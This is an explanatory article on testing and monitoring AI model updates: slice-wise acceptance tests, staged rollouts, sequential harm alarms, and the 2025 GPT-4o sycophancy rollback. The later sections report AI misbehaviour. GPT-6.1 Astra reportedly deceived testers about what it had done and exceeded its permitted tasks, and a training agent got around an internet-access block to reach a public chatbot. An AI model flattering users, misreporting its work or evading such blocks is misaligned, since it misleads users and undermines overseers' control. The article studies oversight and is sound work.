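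An update can preserve a model's average accuracy and still harm users of one language or one group of customers. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test each "slice" of traffic separately and keep the current model unless the candidate passes on every slice. In one simulation with 32 slices, the candidate lost 2.2 points on one slice, more than the 2 points allowed. A rule that released the candidate unless it detected significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence that losses were within the limit.

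The first rule gets worse as slices are added because it requires stronger evidence of harm on each one to avoid false alarms. With a single slice, it released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. But that candidate's loss was only 0.2 points over the budget, and the rule would detect a large loss more often.

In their experiments with real data, Zhang and colleagues tried to update a classifier of handwritten digits, but every run ended with the incumbent still in place. They had about 36 test images per digit and a budget of 3 points. With so few images, Hoeffding's inequality at a 5% error rate requires an observed improvement of about 38 points on every digit. The incumbent was already 94.8% accurate, so no candidate could have passed. Checking each slice separately multiplies the amount of data an operator needs, and that data is hardest to collect for rare groups of users.

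### Releasing a candidate in stages

Shadow tests don't show how users would respond to the candidate. To find out, the operator can give it to a small random share of users, then to larger shares, and return to the incumbent if something goes wrong. At each stage, the operator can use an anytime-valid interval for the increase in harm to decide what to do. If the lower end of the interval is above zero, the operator rolls back. If the upper end is below the loss budget, the operator moves to the next stage, and otherwise keeps collecting data.

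A large service has enough users to detect small or rare harms in a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 79%, using a single test at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 20,000 users in each group. Detecting a harm whose rate doubles from one in 10,000 conversations to two takes about 185,000 conversations in each group, and the trial would cause about 19 extra cases. Checking the results continuously requires somewhat more data, but 185,000 people are less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. It is harder to find a measure that records the harm and to run the trial long enough for the harm to appear.

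Steering is the easiest intervention to roll back, but its best-known public use was a demonstration. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let people talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. It is unclear whether any developer steers a model in ordinary production.

### Watching for harm after release

A model can become worse after a successful release without anyone changing it, because users start asking different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a sequential test for this. It ignores changes in traffic that do no harm and raises an alarm only when

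lower bound on the live error rate > upper bound on the earlier error rate + tolerance

Suppose clinicians review a random sample of medical answers. If the upper bound on the rate of bad answers before release was 6% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the rate after release passes 8%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the operator checks after every answer and the mix of questions keeps changing. The method requires someone to label the sampled answers, though the labels may arrive late.

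Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm, whereas in an acceptance test it limits the chance of accepting a harmful candidate. If the alarm stays off, the model may be fine, or the clinicians may have reviewed too few answers to detect a problem.

The test also reacts slowly to a late change, because it uses the average error since monitoring began. If 5% of the first 10,000 reviewed answers are bad and the rate then jumps to 15%, the average takes about another 4,300 answers to pass 8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a version that starts a new test at every point in time and raises the alarm when any of these tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter when the error rises more. More recent work includes *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for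 Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

Acceptance tests on live traffic also become less reliable when conditions change. When Balachandran simulated bursts of unusual traffic, DISCERN's interval missed the running average in about 16% of runs, above the permitted 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests reduced the miss rate to 6.5%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, expert testing and a trial with users before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the update is a useful test of what staged release can catch. A week after the launch, OpenAI published its early assessment of why these steps failed.

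The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately can't detect a problem that arises only when they are combined.

In the user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their review. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet turned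 that work into a test that a candidate model had to pass. The company gave the good trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

A larger trial would probably not have changed that decision, because the extra ratings would have had the same bias towards flattery. A declared envelope would not have helped much either. OpenAI describes its major GPT-4o updates as changes to personality and helpfulness, which could affect almost any conversation, so the envelope would have covered nearly everything.

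The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday.

The update reached all users within about a day, and OpenAI took two more days to recognise the problem. If OpenAI had kept the update at 5% of users over the weekend, the other 95% would never have received it. But OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the problem, because fewer users would have been giving feedback, one of the signals it was monitoring.

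OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to test some updates with volunteers first. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations,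 which the article does not name.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals. This fits the formal problem of improving one behaviour without letting protected measures fall too far. A more persistent model finishes more tasks but may also be more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask.

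The main difference from 2025 is that OpenAI's tests covered the behaviour that went wrong. It is unknown whether its promises after the GPT-4o update led to this decision. The company was also under heavy scrutiny because its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face that summer.

All three news reports rely on the *Wall Street Journal*, and none gives scores, sample sizes or a threshold, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a threshold set in advance or whether managers judged the results case by case. The public rarely learns about rejected candidates, so this single case can't show how often internal tests stop a harmful model.

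Developers can detect a problem much faster when they know what to look for, as a separate incident that month shows. On 20 September, an agent built on a different OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes. But the training run continued for about another two and a half hours before it was stopped.
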